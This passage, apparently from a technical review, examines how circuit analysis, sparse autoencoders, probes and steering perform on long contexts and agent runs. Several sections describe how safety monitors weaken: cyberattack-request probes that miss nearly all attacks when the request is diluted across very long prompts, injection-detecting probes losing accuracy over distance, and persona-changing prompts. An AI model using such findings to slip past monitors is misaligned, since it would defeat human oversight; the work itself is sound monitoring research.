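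Models can also drift without a human user. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. This matters for agents because much of what they read may be text they wrote themselves.

To keep a model near its usual persona, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value τ for its position on the axis. If the activation h falls below this minimum, they move it back along the axis v:

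h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

When the position ⟨h, v⟩ is above τ, the last term is zero and h is unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, the intervention cut harmful responses to prompts designed to change the model's persona by nearly 60%, without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability. It also reduced harmful behaviour in case studies of conversations that had drifted, so the assistant axis apparently still had its usual effect in those conversations.

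### The same circuit with different inputs

Suppose one part of a circuit marks a claim as factual, and another part uses that mark to determine whether the model acts on the claim. If a conversation changes the mark, the second part can work exactly as it did on a short prompt and still produce a different action. The circuit's attention heads would have the same weights and could attend to the same tokens, so a researcher who compared only weights and attention patterns would conclude that the circuit was intact.

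Activation patching can show which part of a circuit a conversation has changed. If copying an activation from the conversation into the short prompt produces the conversation's answer, the conversation changed that activation and left the later part of the circuit working as before. If the answer stays the same, the conversation may have changed how the later part responds, or the model may not be using that activation at all.

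Circuits that copy text are probably less affected by this problem. To repeat a file path, a retrieval head must identify the path's tokens, but it doesn't need to represent whether the statement containing them is true. A circuit that determines whether the model trusts a tool's output or treats a request as harmful depends more on the kinds of representation that shifted in these conversations.

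The results on coding conversations are somewhat reassuring for coding agents, but those conversations had only a user and a model, no tools, and at most 15 turns. Researchers could test an agent directly by asking it the same questions at turn 5 and turn 60, and separately varying the subject and the role of the text in between.

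## How feature dictionaries and probes trained on short text perform on long text

The tools researchers use to read a model's activations can also fail in a long context. Many recent circuits connect features from a dictionary that researchers train separately, usually on text far shorter than an agent's context. If the dictionary describes long-context activations badly, a circuit may seem to disappear even though the model still uses it. Probes, small classifiers trained on activations, can fail similarly.

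### Training a sparse autoencoder

Most dictionaries come from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 of them on Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 features. The training works roughly like this:

1. The researchers cut each document to 1,024 tokens, run the model on it, and save the activation x at every token. They shuffle the saved activations so that the SAE doesn't get long runs from the same document.
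2. The SAE's encoder gives each feature i a strength of zero or more, fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).
3. The SAE keeps the 50 strongest features and sets the rest to zero.
4. The decoder adds up the directions dᵢ of those features, weighted by strength, to get a reconstruction x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

After training, He and colleagues replaced the rule in step 3 with a fixed threshold. An average of 50 features pass it on the training text, but the number can be higher or lower on other text.

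Training length matters because an SAE can learn only the features that occur in its training text. Suppose a model has a feature for "this fix has already failed" that becomes active only after thousands of tokens of debugging. An SAE trained on 1,024-token documents would not learn it. A circuit diagram built with that SAE would put the information in the error term, the part of the activation that the SAE leaves unexplained, or spread it across features that fit less well.

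Some training texts are much shorter than 1,024 tokens. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used 64-token texts in all their experiments, including those for a 16-million-feature SAE trained on GPT-4. Even at that length, when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

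### Reconstruction error at later positions

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) measured how the error changes over the first 1,024 tokens of a text. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, it rose quickly from near zero over the first few tokens. For attention outputs it was nearly flat after about 100 tokens, while for the residual stream it levelled off more gradually. For MLP outputs it peaked at about the tenth token and then fell slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention does more processing when there is more text to draw on, whereas much of the processing in MLPs deals with short phrases.

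He et al. tested their SAEs well beyond the training length, on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active features had risen from 50 to 55. The decline in performance levelled off by about 8,192 tokens.

The 12% may overstate the effect of length. The training data includes the easy tokens at the start of every document, which lower its average error, and the long documents came from a different collection, so their content differs too. But an average can hide large errors on a few tokens. A circuit that copies a file path depends on the few tokens in the path, and an SAE could reconstruct those badly while its average error barely changed.

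No published work appears to measure reconstruction error at tens of thousands of tokens, even in 2025 or 2026. The coding agent that reached 20,000 tokens by turn 60 had a much longer context than any used in these tests.

A change of format seems to do less harm. He et al. applied their SAEs, trained on ordinary documents, to the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B as it read about 4,000 real chat histories. They found no significant decline in how well the model predicted text from the SAEs' reconstructions, except with the final-layer SAEs.

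### The assumption that tokens are independent

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that the way researchers train SAEs is a poor match for text of any length. The loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each token. Minimising it amounts to assuming that

P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) = P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

where zₜ is the list of feature strengths at token t and P is the same at every position. Under this assumption, 400 tokens about neuroscience give no clue to which features will be active at the next token, and token 5,000 needs as many active features as token 5.

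Language models' activations fit neither prediction. Lubana and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the activations vary in at each position, and found that the number rises steadily through a text. They also found that, with 500 tokens of context, a combination of earlier activations accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current one.

They also prove that an SAE allowed too few features must use different sets of features for activations that are very close together if it is to reconstruct them accurately. This happens, for example, when the activations around some point can vary in 60 independent ways but the SAE may use only 50 features. A researcher comparing a short prompt with a long one could then see different features in the circuit even though the model's own representation had hardly changed.

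The assumption doesn't force an SAE's features to be independent, because the encoder reads activations that already contain information from earlier text. A feature can therefore stay active throughout a passage. With a fixed threshold, the number of active features can also grow, as it did in *Llama Scope*. The effects measured there were small. The error levelled off by 8,192 tokens, but it should have kept climbing if activations kept needing more features at a steady rate. The mismatch is real, but nobody has measured how much it affects SAEs at the context lengths agents reach.

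### Separating old information from new

To fix the mismatch, Lubana and colleagues propose temporal feature analysis, which splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer predicts the first part from earlier tokens, and a standard SAE encodes the rest, which is the information new to the current token. On Gemma-2-2B, this method reconstructed activations about as well as the best standard SAE. Its error was 0.139 on stories (against 0.152 for the SAE), 0.139 on web text (the same as the SAE), and 0.152 on code (against 0.149).

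The predictable part contained structure that standard SAEs mostly missed. In stories, it stayed similar within an event and changed when a new one began. Lubana and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which a model infers a hidden map from a random walk between unrelated words. After a 500-token walk, the predictable part showed the map clearly, while standard SAE features showed it only partially. When the researchers replaced the predictable part at the last token with another word's, the model's next prediction changed as the map implied for four of the nine words. The same edit with standard features worked for none. A circuit drawn with standard features could therefore miss meanings that a model has learned from its context.

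The predictable part isn't sparse, so it doesn't reduce to a short list of features that a person can name. The tests also used short text. The dialogue test used only the first 350 tokens of each conversation, which were mostly a single turn.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that even standard SAE features leave a trace after they activate. The residual stream stays aligned with the feature's direction for some time, and the alignment fades more slowly in real documents than in sentences spliced together from different documents. The rate of fading varies widely from feature to feature. Their SAE therefore learns a separate persistence λ for each feature and keeps a running state:

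hₜ = λ·hₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)·aₜ

Here aₜ is the feature's strength at the current token, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from the states h. A feature with λ near 0 is fast and follows the current token, while one with λ near 1 is slow and averages over many tokens. The SAE explained 93% of the variance in Pythia-160M's activations, against 94% for the best standard SAE, and both explained 73% in Gemma-2-2B. Most features were fast. The slowest 1% tended to track broad subjects, and a classifier using them identified a text's current subject nearly as well as one using features chosen with subject labels.

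Luo and colleagues then tried the method on agent runs in which a tool's output sometimes contained a malicious instruction. They replayed the runs through Gemma-2-2B, trained a probe to detect the instruction at the end of the untrusted text, and tested the same probe up to 350 tokens later. The probe was most accurate at first with fast features or a standard SAE, but its accuracy then fell towards chance as the distance grew, while slow features let it detect the instruction more reliably at longer distances.

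Some of that memory is in the SAE rather than the model, since the SAE's running state would keep a trace of the instruction even if Gemma's activations had lost it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that both this decaying state and fresh activations of the same features could explain the result. They also steered Gemma along the slow features' directions just before it judged whether an injection had occurred, and this shifted its answer more consistently than steering with standard features did. The directions therefore affect the monitoring model, but the test doesn't show that they affected the agent, which was a different model.

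The running state also can't span a long agent run by itself. Luo and colleagues cap λ at 0.999, so a feature keeps at most 70% of its state after 350 tokens and about two billionths after 20,000. Over that distance, the model would have to activate the feature again. They trained the SAEs on sequences of 256 tokens, so training never rewarded retaining a feature's state for longer than that.

### Features for whole turns and passages

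A third repair is to train the SAE on whole turns of a conversation instead of single tokens. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over each turn and trained an SAE on the averages. Details that vary from token to token mostly cancel out, while topic and style remain. A standard SAE is a poor substitute because its normalised error was 0.162 on single tokens but 0.355 on averages, which are unlike anything in its training data.

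They tried the turn-averaged SAE on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, roughly 150 times as long as an average training example. For comparison, they added up a standard SAE's features over every token of the same document and kept the top 128. On a 30,023-token research paper about computer graphics, the turn-averaged SAE found features for computer graphics and the standard SAE found none. On a financial document, only the turn-averaged SAE found a feature for macroeconomics.

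This is the published test closest in length to an agent's context, but it only compares lists of feature descriptions on example documents. Der and colleagues do not report reconstruction error for these documents, or any experiment that changes a feature to see how the model responds. The turn-averaged SAE's list for the graphics paper also included a feature for video game tips and lore, so its descriptions may not all be accurate.

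Averaging features over each turn or tool output makes circuits in long conversations much smaller. A graph with 128 features per token in each of four layers would have 25.6 million possible nodes for a 50,000-token context. If that context had 120 turns and tool outputs, a graph of their averages would have at most 61,440 nodes. Der and colleagues used such a graph on a 14-turn chat in which the model went from refusing a request to producing repetitive nonsense. They traced the nonsense back through a feature for jailbreak attempts to earlier turns about nuclear weapons. With standard features, they traced it to "chemical compound names" and "JSON" instead.

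The graph's connections come from an approximation that treats the model as linear around its current activations. When Der and colleagues tested the connections by changing features slightly, the predicted effects matched the observed ones less closely as conversations grew from two turns to six, whichever SAE they used. Longer conversations probably contain more indirect effects that the approximation leaves out, so a 60-turn graph would need checking with direct interventions.

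Averages over shorter passages also help. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens from Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The Mean-Chunk version reconstructs a chunk's average activation. The Cross-Chunk version uses one chunk to predict the average activation of a neighbouring chunk, which favours information shared between passages over exact wording.

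In a random sample, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features represented a concept or function rather than surface wording, compared with 17.2% for a standard SAE. Mean-Chunk features also detected 66% of cases where a model's reasoning turned back from a failed approach, even after the researchers removed cues such as "wait", while standard features detected under 5%. Cross-Chunk features were tested on matching a passage to another from the same document that shared few words with it. They ranked the right passage in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE.

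These results provide little evidence about long contexts, because Wang and colleagues ran the model on each chunk separately and restarted the position count every time, so no token could attend to anything outside its own chunk. A chunk-level SAE might describe an agent's 40th tool output well, but the experiments didn't test it on activations that depend on the previous 39.

Averaging also discards token-level information that some circuits use. The turn-averaged SAE had a normalised error of 1.799 on single tokens, which is worse than the error of 1 it would get by outputting zero. It could help explain why an agent became suspicious of a tool's output, but it couldn't show which token a retrieval head copied from that output.

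### Probes on long inputs

Averaging can make a probe fail outright. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their simplest probe has one direction w and averages the score over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts, then tested on long ones made by adding code repositories to a request. The long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

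| How the probe combines tokens | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention-weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, tested with a maximum | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
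| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

The first two probes learn their direction in the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores. The second takes a moving average of the scores, with half the weight on the current token, and uses the highest value that average reaches. This change cut the share of attacks missed on long prompts from 99.13% to 1.73%.

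Averaging could cause the failure. If each of 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 4 and every other token scores −1, the average is 2.3 with 50 other tokens but almost exactly −1 with 900,000, even though the request's scores haven't changed. An attention-weighted average has the same weakness because it uses a softmax, so the probe's attention on the request becomes diluted as an attention head's does.

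Taking the maximum over tokens has the opposite weakness, because every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. The linear probe's false alarm rate on long prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.55%. That increase is still much smaller than length alone would predict. If harmless short prompts had 1,000 tokens and every token carried the same independent risk, a 1.01% false alarm rate on them would imply a false alarm on nearly every 900,000-token prompt.

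### Whether the direction still works

These results suggest that dilution of the pooled score caused most of the failure, but the linear probes alone don't prove it. The probes raised so many false alarms that some of the "detected" attacks may have been flagged because of a stray line of code instead of the request. The long attacks also used different requests from the short ones, and the requests in the long attacks may have been easier to detect.

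The probe with 10-token windows gives better evidence. It was trained only on short prompts, yet it detected 97% of long attacks and raised a false alarm on only 1.23% of long harmless prompts. Stray code can't account for many of its detections, so its scores must still have distinguished harmful requests from ordinary text. However, this probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, so the result isn't evidence about a single linear direction.

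The position of the request also matters. Kramár and colleagues put it at the start of some prompts, at the end of others, and just before the last repository in the rest. When the request comes first, its tokens can't attend to the code that follows, so the probe gives them the same scores as in a short prompt. Those prompts therefore test only how the probe combines scores. The other two placements test whether the activations remain readable after a long stretch of code.

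Kramár and colleagues report one figure for all three placements, but it still limits how many attacks the windowed probe could have missed in the two later ones. If each placement made up a third of the prompts, and all the missed attacks were in the later two, the probe would still have caught about 95% of the attacks there. What it learned from short prompts therefore probably carried over to requests that followed a lot of code. Comparing its scores on the same request with and without the preceding code would test this directly.

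Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. This is one reason to keep training probes on short text and instead change how they combine scores.

The best way to combine scores depends on what the researcher wants to detect. Der and colleagues found a similar trade-off with features. Using each feature's maximum over a turn, a language model picked the right text from ten candidates 95.0% of the time, compared with 73.9% using each feature's average. But the averages gave a more complete description of the turn in 87.9% of comparisons. The maximum is better suited to detecting a malicious instruction on one line of a log, and the average to detecting a tone or persona that runs through a whole reply.

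Neither helps if the direction has changed its meaning, as the factuality direction did during the conversation about chakras.

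## Applying circuit methods to long contexts and real agent runs

Researchers have tested retrieval heads, lookup mechanisms and probes on long text, but they have rarely traced a whole circuit on it, partly because of the memory and computing time required. The usual methods also work best when researchers can compare two nearly identical prompts and when few components are responsible for the behavior. Both conditions may fail in a real agent run.

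### What it costs to look inside a long context

An attention pattern has one weight for each pair of tokens, so its size grows with the square of the context length. In *Stream*, Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) calculate that one head's pattern over 100,000 tokens takes 20 GB. They put the total for every head in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, at 3.84 TB, but their own inputs (34 layers of 8 heads, at 20 GB per head) give 5.44 TB. For a 15-token sentence, the patterns for all 272 heads would take about 120 KB.

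Models can run on long contexts because they don't store full attention patterns. FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention exactly, computes each pattern in blocks and never holds the whole pattern in memory. A researcher who wants to see where every head attended has to save these blocks, which the software normally discards.

The memory needed depends on what the researcher wants to know. To see where every head attended as the model generated one particular token, they need only one row of each attention pattern, which totals about 54 MB for Gemma 3 4B at 100,000 tokens. This helps explain how studies of retrieval heads could reach 50,000 tokens, since they look only at the tokens the model generates. But a circuit also has earlier stages at other positions, such as the second "John" in the IOI sentence, and in a long context the researcher doesn't know those positions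 in advance.

Longer contexts also require more interventions. Patching the residual stream once at every layer and token takes 180 runs for a 15-token sentence in GPT-2 small and 1.7 million runs for 50,000 tokens in a 34-layer model. Patching whole spans, such as one tool result at a time, would reduce the number of runs but wouldn't show which token in the span mattered.

### Attribution graphs on long prompts

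Ameisen and colleagues call their diagrams of interacting features attribution graphs. They warn that the graphs are too large to view in full, especially for longer prompts, and that even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. They typically prune nine-tenths of the nodes, which leaves a graph that explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

Interpreting what remains also takes people time. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits takes a few hours even for prompts of tens of words. Handling the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning would require a better method and better ways to make sense of its output, perhaps with help from AI. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Both date from March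 2025. Der and colleagues later tried to deal with size by building a graph of turn averages for a 14-turn chat.

A smaller graph still wouldn't explain why the heads attended where they did, because the method holds attention fixed. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer, leaving out the induction step. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but not to whatever identified 1945 as the right year. Similarly, if an agent picked one file path out of fifty, the graph wouldn't explain why the heads attended to that path.

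Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues write in *Progress on Attention* that the core remaining problem is explaining why models attend where they do. They are trying to break a head's attention scores into a sum of parts, each from one query feature paired with one key feature. Each part assigns a score to every pair of tokens, so storing them all for a 100,000-token context would take a 100,000-by-100,000 table for each feature instead of each head. In the simplest version, two lists of 100,000 numbers are enough to reconstruct each table, so the memory problem may be avoidable.

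### Pruning attention with Stream

Rosser and colleagues' approach is to find the few attention links that matter without ever storing the full pattern. Their algorithm, Stream, works separately on each head:

1. It groups the tokens into blocks, for example of 32 tokens each. For each block of queries, it divides the context into k stretches.
2. It cuts every stretch in half and scores each half by how well the queries match the first block of keys in it. It keeps the k halves with the highest scores.
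3. It repeats the second step until each remaining stretch is a single block, then masks everything else.
4. It searches for the smallest k at which the model still generates the same next two tokens as before.

Stream's memory use grows in proportion to the context length, and its running time grows only slightly faster. On reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Stream removed 97% to 99% of the links. On a needle-in-a-haystack task with Gemma 3 1B, it removed 90% to 96% of the links at lengths up to 20,000 tokens and left a visible path from the needle to the output.

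Rosser and colleagues also compared two masks in a 1,000-token context, one with six blocks per query, which was just enough for retrieval, and one with three, which was too few. The links present only in the larger mask showed the needle's information reaching the output by two routes, one through the blocks soon after the needle and the other through the last few blocks. If this holds up, the model passes the information along in stages, which a test of only the final token's attention would miss.

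However, Stream can discard an important link. In a 20,000-token context with k = 25, each half contains about 12 blocks after the first cut, and only the first block affects the score. If a file path is in the seventh block, Stream keeps it only if the first block also happens to match the query well. The search in step 4 can compensate by raising k, but it stops as soon as two output tokens match. In Rosser and colleagues' tests, the rest of the output usually matched by then too, but an agent's next action could depend on a token much later in its reply.

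Pruning also changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. Stream removes links before softmax, so the surviving tokens share all of the head's attention. If 96% of the competing tokens are gone, attention is diluted much less. A head that finds the needle under the mask might therefore fail to find it in the intact model. Similarly, the IOI circuit alone did better than the full GPT-2 small on prompts with extra repeated names. Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims, and their method leaves out MLPs. They also follow earlier advice not to prune the first three layers, where attention is spread more widely.

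One of their results seems to suggest that heads change with context length. They looked for "receiver heads", whose attention concentrates on a few parts of the text, and identified different heads at different lengths. But they ranked heads by how sharply peaked their attention was, which can change with length even if a head keeps doing the same job. They also found these heads harder to identify in longer contexts. Their comparison across lengths is therefore weaker evidence than masking the same heads at several lengths, as Bayram did.

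### Training a model to attend to less

Another option is to change the model so that its circuits are small to begin with. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added an on-off gate to every attention link and continued training:

output at i = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ · Aᵢⱼ · vⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the usual attention weight, vⱼ is the value at token j, and the gate gᵢⱼ is 0 or 1. The probability that a gate is open depends on the match between the query and the key. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while requiring the model to predict text about as well as it did originally. If its predictions get worse than a set limit, training automatically puts less weight on closing gates.

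The share of links with open gates fell to 0.22% in GPT-2 and 0.44% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, with little loss in prediction. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to explain 90% of the original GPT-2's behaviour when copying a string of letters, but only 9 in the sparse version. Across several tasks, the sparse circuits had 5 to 97 times fewer connections. Sparse attention also cut the time needed to identify which heads were responsible for an attribution graph's connections from hours to minutes.

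Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens and OLMo on sequences of 512. For a preliminary test at greater length, they trained dense and sparse versions of Llama 3.2 1B with a window of 8,192 tokens. The sparse model had about 0.4% of its links open and scored 0.919 on a needle-in-a-haystack task, while the dense model scored 0.918. So a sparse model can retrieve text at that length, but they didn't search for circuits in this test. They describe interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge.

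Unlike Stream, this method removes attention links after softmax, so the excluded tokens still count in the denominator and dilute attention on the relevant token. In principle, that makes a sparse model better for studying dilution.

The circuits belong to the sparse model, though. Only 40% to 50% of the most important heads on the IOI and number-comparison tasks were the same before and after the extra training. Individual attention links overlapped by 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. A circuit from the sparse version therefore can't show what the original model does at turn 60. The circuit would be more useful if a developer ran the sparse model as the agent, because it would then describe the system people use.

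### A web agent that invents buttons

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to apply these tools to a working agent. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a web agent on live sites. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a simplified description of the page, and a list of available actions. They instructed the model to use only the listed actions, and it wrote one sentence of reasoning before choosing one.

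Across 300 runs, the model took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them referred to page elements that weren't on the list. In one run, it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car retailer CarMax's site. It tried to type into a search box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the page had no such box. Clicking "Shop" would have been a valid action.

Many of the invented elements had names such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore", which suited the task but not the page. To see when these words emerged, Aghzal and colleagues converted the residual stream at each layer into its highest-scoring word. By layers 21 to 27 (the last of the model's 28 layers), these words had stabilised as generic labels in the failed cases and as real page elements in the valid ones.

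### Predicting and correcting the error

Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether an action would be invalid, and tested them on runs not used in training. At the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, the best probe had an AUC of 0.80, meaning it would score a random invalid action higher than a random valid one 80% of the time.

Probes did better once the model began to write the selector, the code that identifies a page element, and then worked well even in the first layer. Some of this accuracy may come from obvious cues in the text, since the model has already written its reasoning and whether it will click or type. Comparing the probes with a classifier trained only on the text would show how much the activations add. The prediction at the end of the prompt can't depend on reasoning in the response, so it is stronger evidence that the error begins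 to form before the model responds.

They then turned the probe into a steering direction and added it to the residual stream, pushing the model towards valid actions. Steering worked best at the start of the selector, at layer 17. To test whether the direction also worked with another prompt format, they replaced the JSON list of actions with a numbered list and applied the same direction.

| Steering strength | Invalid actions fixed, JSON | Valid actions broken, JSON | Invalid actions fixed, numbered list | Valid actions broken, numbered list |
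|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

If the best JSON result held for all 2,071 actions, steering would reduce the share of invalid ones from 32.6% to about 9.5%. About half of that 9.5% would be new errors caused by steering. An action counts as fixed if it is on the list, even if it doesn't help with the task. The percentages imply that the test included only about 41 invalid actions, and 85.4% is the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, so the true rate may be lower.

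Steering at the end of the prompt was much less effective, even though the probe could already predict the error from the same kind of signal there. At best, it fixed 41.5% of invalid actions and broke 10.8% of valid ones. A decision that can be read early may still change later, or may also be represented at other tokens.

The numbered list lowered the fix rate by 27 percentage points at the highest strength shown, although the task and page elements were the same. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the direction mixes information about the error with information about format. The direction still fixed more than half of the errors, so it wasn't purely a format signal. A test of context length therefore has to keep the format constant. Otherwise, a direction could appear to fail in long contexts only because the agent's tools print their results differently.

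A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text was less informative. The ten features at layer 27 that differed most between valid and invalid cases mostly promoted unrelated words. But features in the last layer usually concern the next token, and the word a feature promotes may reveal little about a plan. The result doesn't rule out clearer features in the middle layers, where the probe and steering worked best.

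### Searching for the responsible components

Aghzal and colleagues also looked for attention heads and MLPs that caused the error. They added noise to one head at a time and multiplied one MLP's output by ten. Most heads had little effect. The stronger interventions could turn a valid action into an invalid one, but they often produced garbled code instead of a plausible button such as "Search".

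They then changed several components at once. The best combination tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of invalid actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. Since there were about twice as many valid actions as invalid ones, the new errors would cancel more than half of the gain from the fixes.

Another experiment tested which part of the prompt led the model to write "Search" by adding noise to one part at a time, then restoring clean activations to see which ones brought back the original answer. Noise in the task description or at the start of the selector left the probability of "Search" at about 0.67 to 0.68. Noise in the list of actions lowered it to 0.325, and restoring the residual stream in the last layer raised it by 0.36.

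This shows that the list matters but gives little evidence about which components use it. Restoring the last layer at the token where the model makes its prediction brings back the original answer almost by definition. Restoring only the output of attention or of an MLP recovered at most 0.075. The experiment also doesn't identify which property of the list leads the model to invent a search box.

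### A second route through the agent's history

Aghzal and colleagues also added noise to the list of actions at steps where the agent chose correctly. These results are the most relevant to whether circuits persist. If the chosen selector value appeared nowhere else in the prompt, the model's choice changed. But in half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same value in an earlier action. It could then recover the value from its own history, and its choice stayed the same.

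At the first step of a run there is no history, so a circuit found there has to read from the list. By the third step, the prompt may contain the same value twice, once in the list and once in the history. A researcher who corrupted the list at both steps would then find that the model needed the list at the first step but not at the third. They might wrongly conclude that the original circuit had stopped working, when it could still be working with the history as a second source.

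Short prompts can also have two paths that are each sufficient, but an agent's own actions create the extra path during a run. Their agent saw at most its last three steps. An agent that keeps its whole history might have dozens of copies of the same file path or setting in its context.

This second route may use the same retrieval heads, which would read the value from the list at one step and from the history at another, or it may use different heads that specialise in the agent's earlier output. To tell these apart, researchers could corrupt the list and the history, separately and together, and check which heads' output changes each time. If the same heads carry the value from both sources, the components have persisted and only the source they read from has changed.

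A copy in the history can also cause mistakes. If a website changes between steps, an earlier action may name a button that no longer exists, and a head that correctly copies that name would produce an invalid action. Compaction could remove the copy, and the model would then have to rely on the list again.

Long reasoning causes a similar problem for methods that trace an answer back to the prompt. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* reports that tools built for short answers become extremely slow on long reasoning and tend to attribute the answer to the model's intermediate reasoning instead of the original input. In an agent's run, that attribution may be partly correct. If the model copied a value from its earlier action, and that value originally came from a page, a full explanation needs to include both the action as the immediate source and the page as the earlier source.

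### Do localisation and stable baselines really break down?

Aghzal and colleagues argue that two assumptions behind circuit research fail for agents. One is that a few components and token positions account for the behaviour. The other is that the researcher has a stable baseline for comparison, which is hard to get when each action changes the next prompt.

To test the second, they removed the agent's chosen action from the list and ran the agent again. The agent named a nonexistent element in only 38% of cases. By the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28.1% of the time, and the two runs were often on quite different pages. Swapping activations between them at later steps would therefore mix many differences together.

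This is a serious obstacle to explaining how one choice affects an entire run, but researchers can still test whether a circuit operates at step 8. They can save the exact prompt from that step, change one item in it and compare only the next action. The two runs can't diverge because the website never has to respond. The 38% of cases where the removal caused an error are also useful, because each gives a pair of prompts that differ by one list entry. Replacing the entry with another of the same length, instead of deleting it, would keep the token positions aligned. The results would apply only to steps where the action depended on that entry, but researchers usually select prompts this way for short tasks too.

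The evidence that the computation is spread across many components is also inconclusive, because weak effects from single heads are common even on short prompts, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit showed. Jermyn and colleagues found that attention behaviours are often spread over several heads in an ordinary 18-layer model that wasn't running as an agent. When they limited each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy.

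Multiplying outputs by three or ten is also a crude test, since it pushes activations outside their normal range. The garbled code suggests that some of these interventions simply damaged the model. Aghzal and colleagues selected components by their effect at the start of the selector's value, even though probes could predict the error much earlier. Their invalid actions may also have had several causes. If one circuit causes the model to invent search boxes and another causes it to misread a list, no single adjustment would fix both, and averaging over all the cases would make each circuit's effect look weak.

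The steering result suggests that part of the process is fairly compact, since changing one direction at one layer and one token fixed most of the errors in the test. This doesn't locate a circuit, because many heads may contribute to that direction. Researchers could start by tracing which components write to the direction on a saved prompt, then check whether the same components do so at a later step.

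Their objection about input positions is stronger. The same choice can depend on the list in one step and on the history in another, so averaging over steps would mix the two cases. Researchers could reduce the problem by grouping steps by where the chosen value appears, as Aghzal and colleagues did for their noise experiment.

An earlier draft of the study, *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, adds that a failure may become visible well after the step that caused it. If an agent commits to the wrong website at step 3, every head could work normally at step 8 and still produce a useless action. The draft also notes that identical computations can have different results if a website changes. Such a change affects whether an action succeeds, but not whether the circuit that selected it still operates.

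None of the experiments isolates length. The study has no matched short-prompt version of the task, so its results can't show whether a circuit that works on a simple choice fails in a longer run. A web page is also more complicated than an IOI sentence, and the agent never took more than ten steps. A suitable control would start with a short list of actions and no history, then add irrelevant page elements, neutral text and earlier steps one at a time. If the same components fixed the error in the short version but not after neutral text was added, length would be a plausible cause. If they failed only when the list contained more buttons with similar names, competition between those buttons would be a better explanation.

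### Following features through a transcript

Probes and steering test one step at a time. Tracking a feature over a whole run could show when a plan or mistaken belief first appears and whether it lasts, but it matters which model the feature comes from.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to agent transcripts on a large scale. Its main autoencoder has about 262,000 features, and the method saves up to 100 of the most active features at each token. To see how agents' behaviour changes over training, the method keeps only features active in the agents' own output, excluding system prompts, tool results and environment updates.

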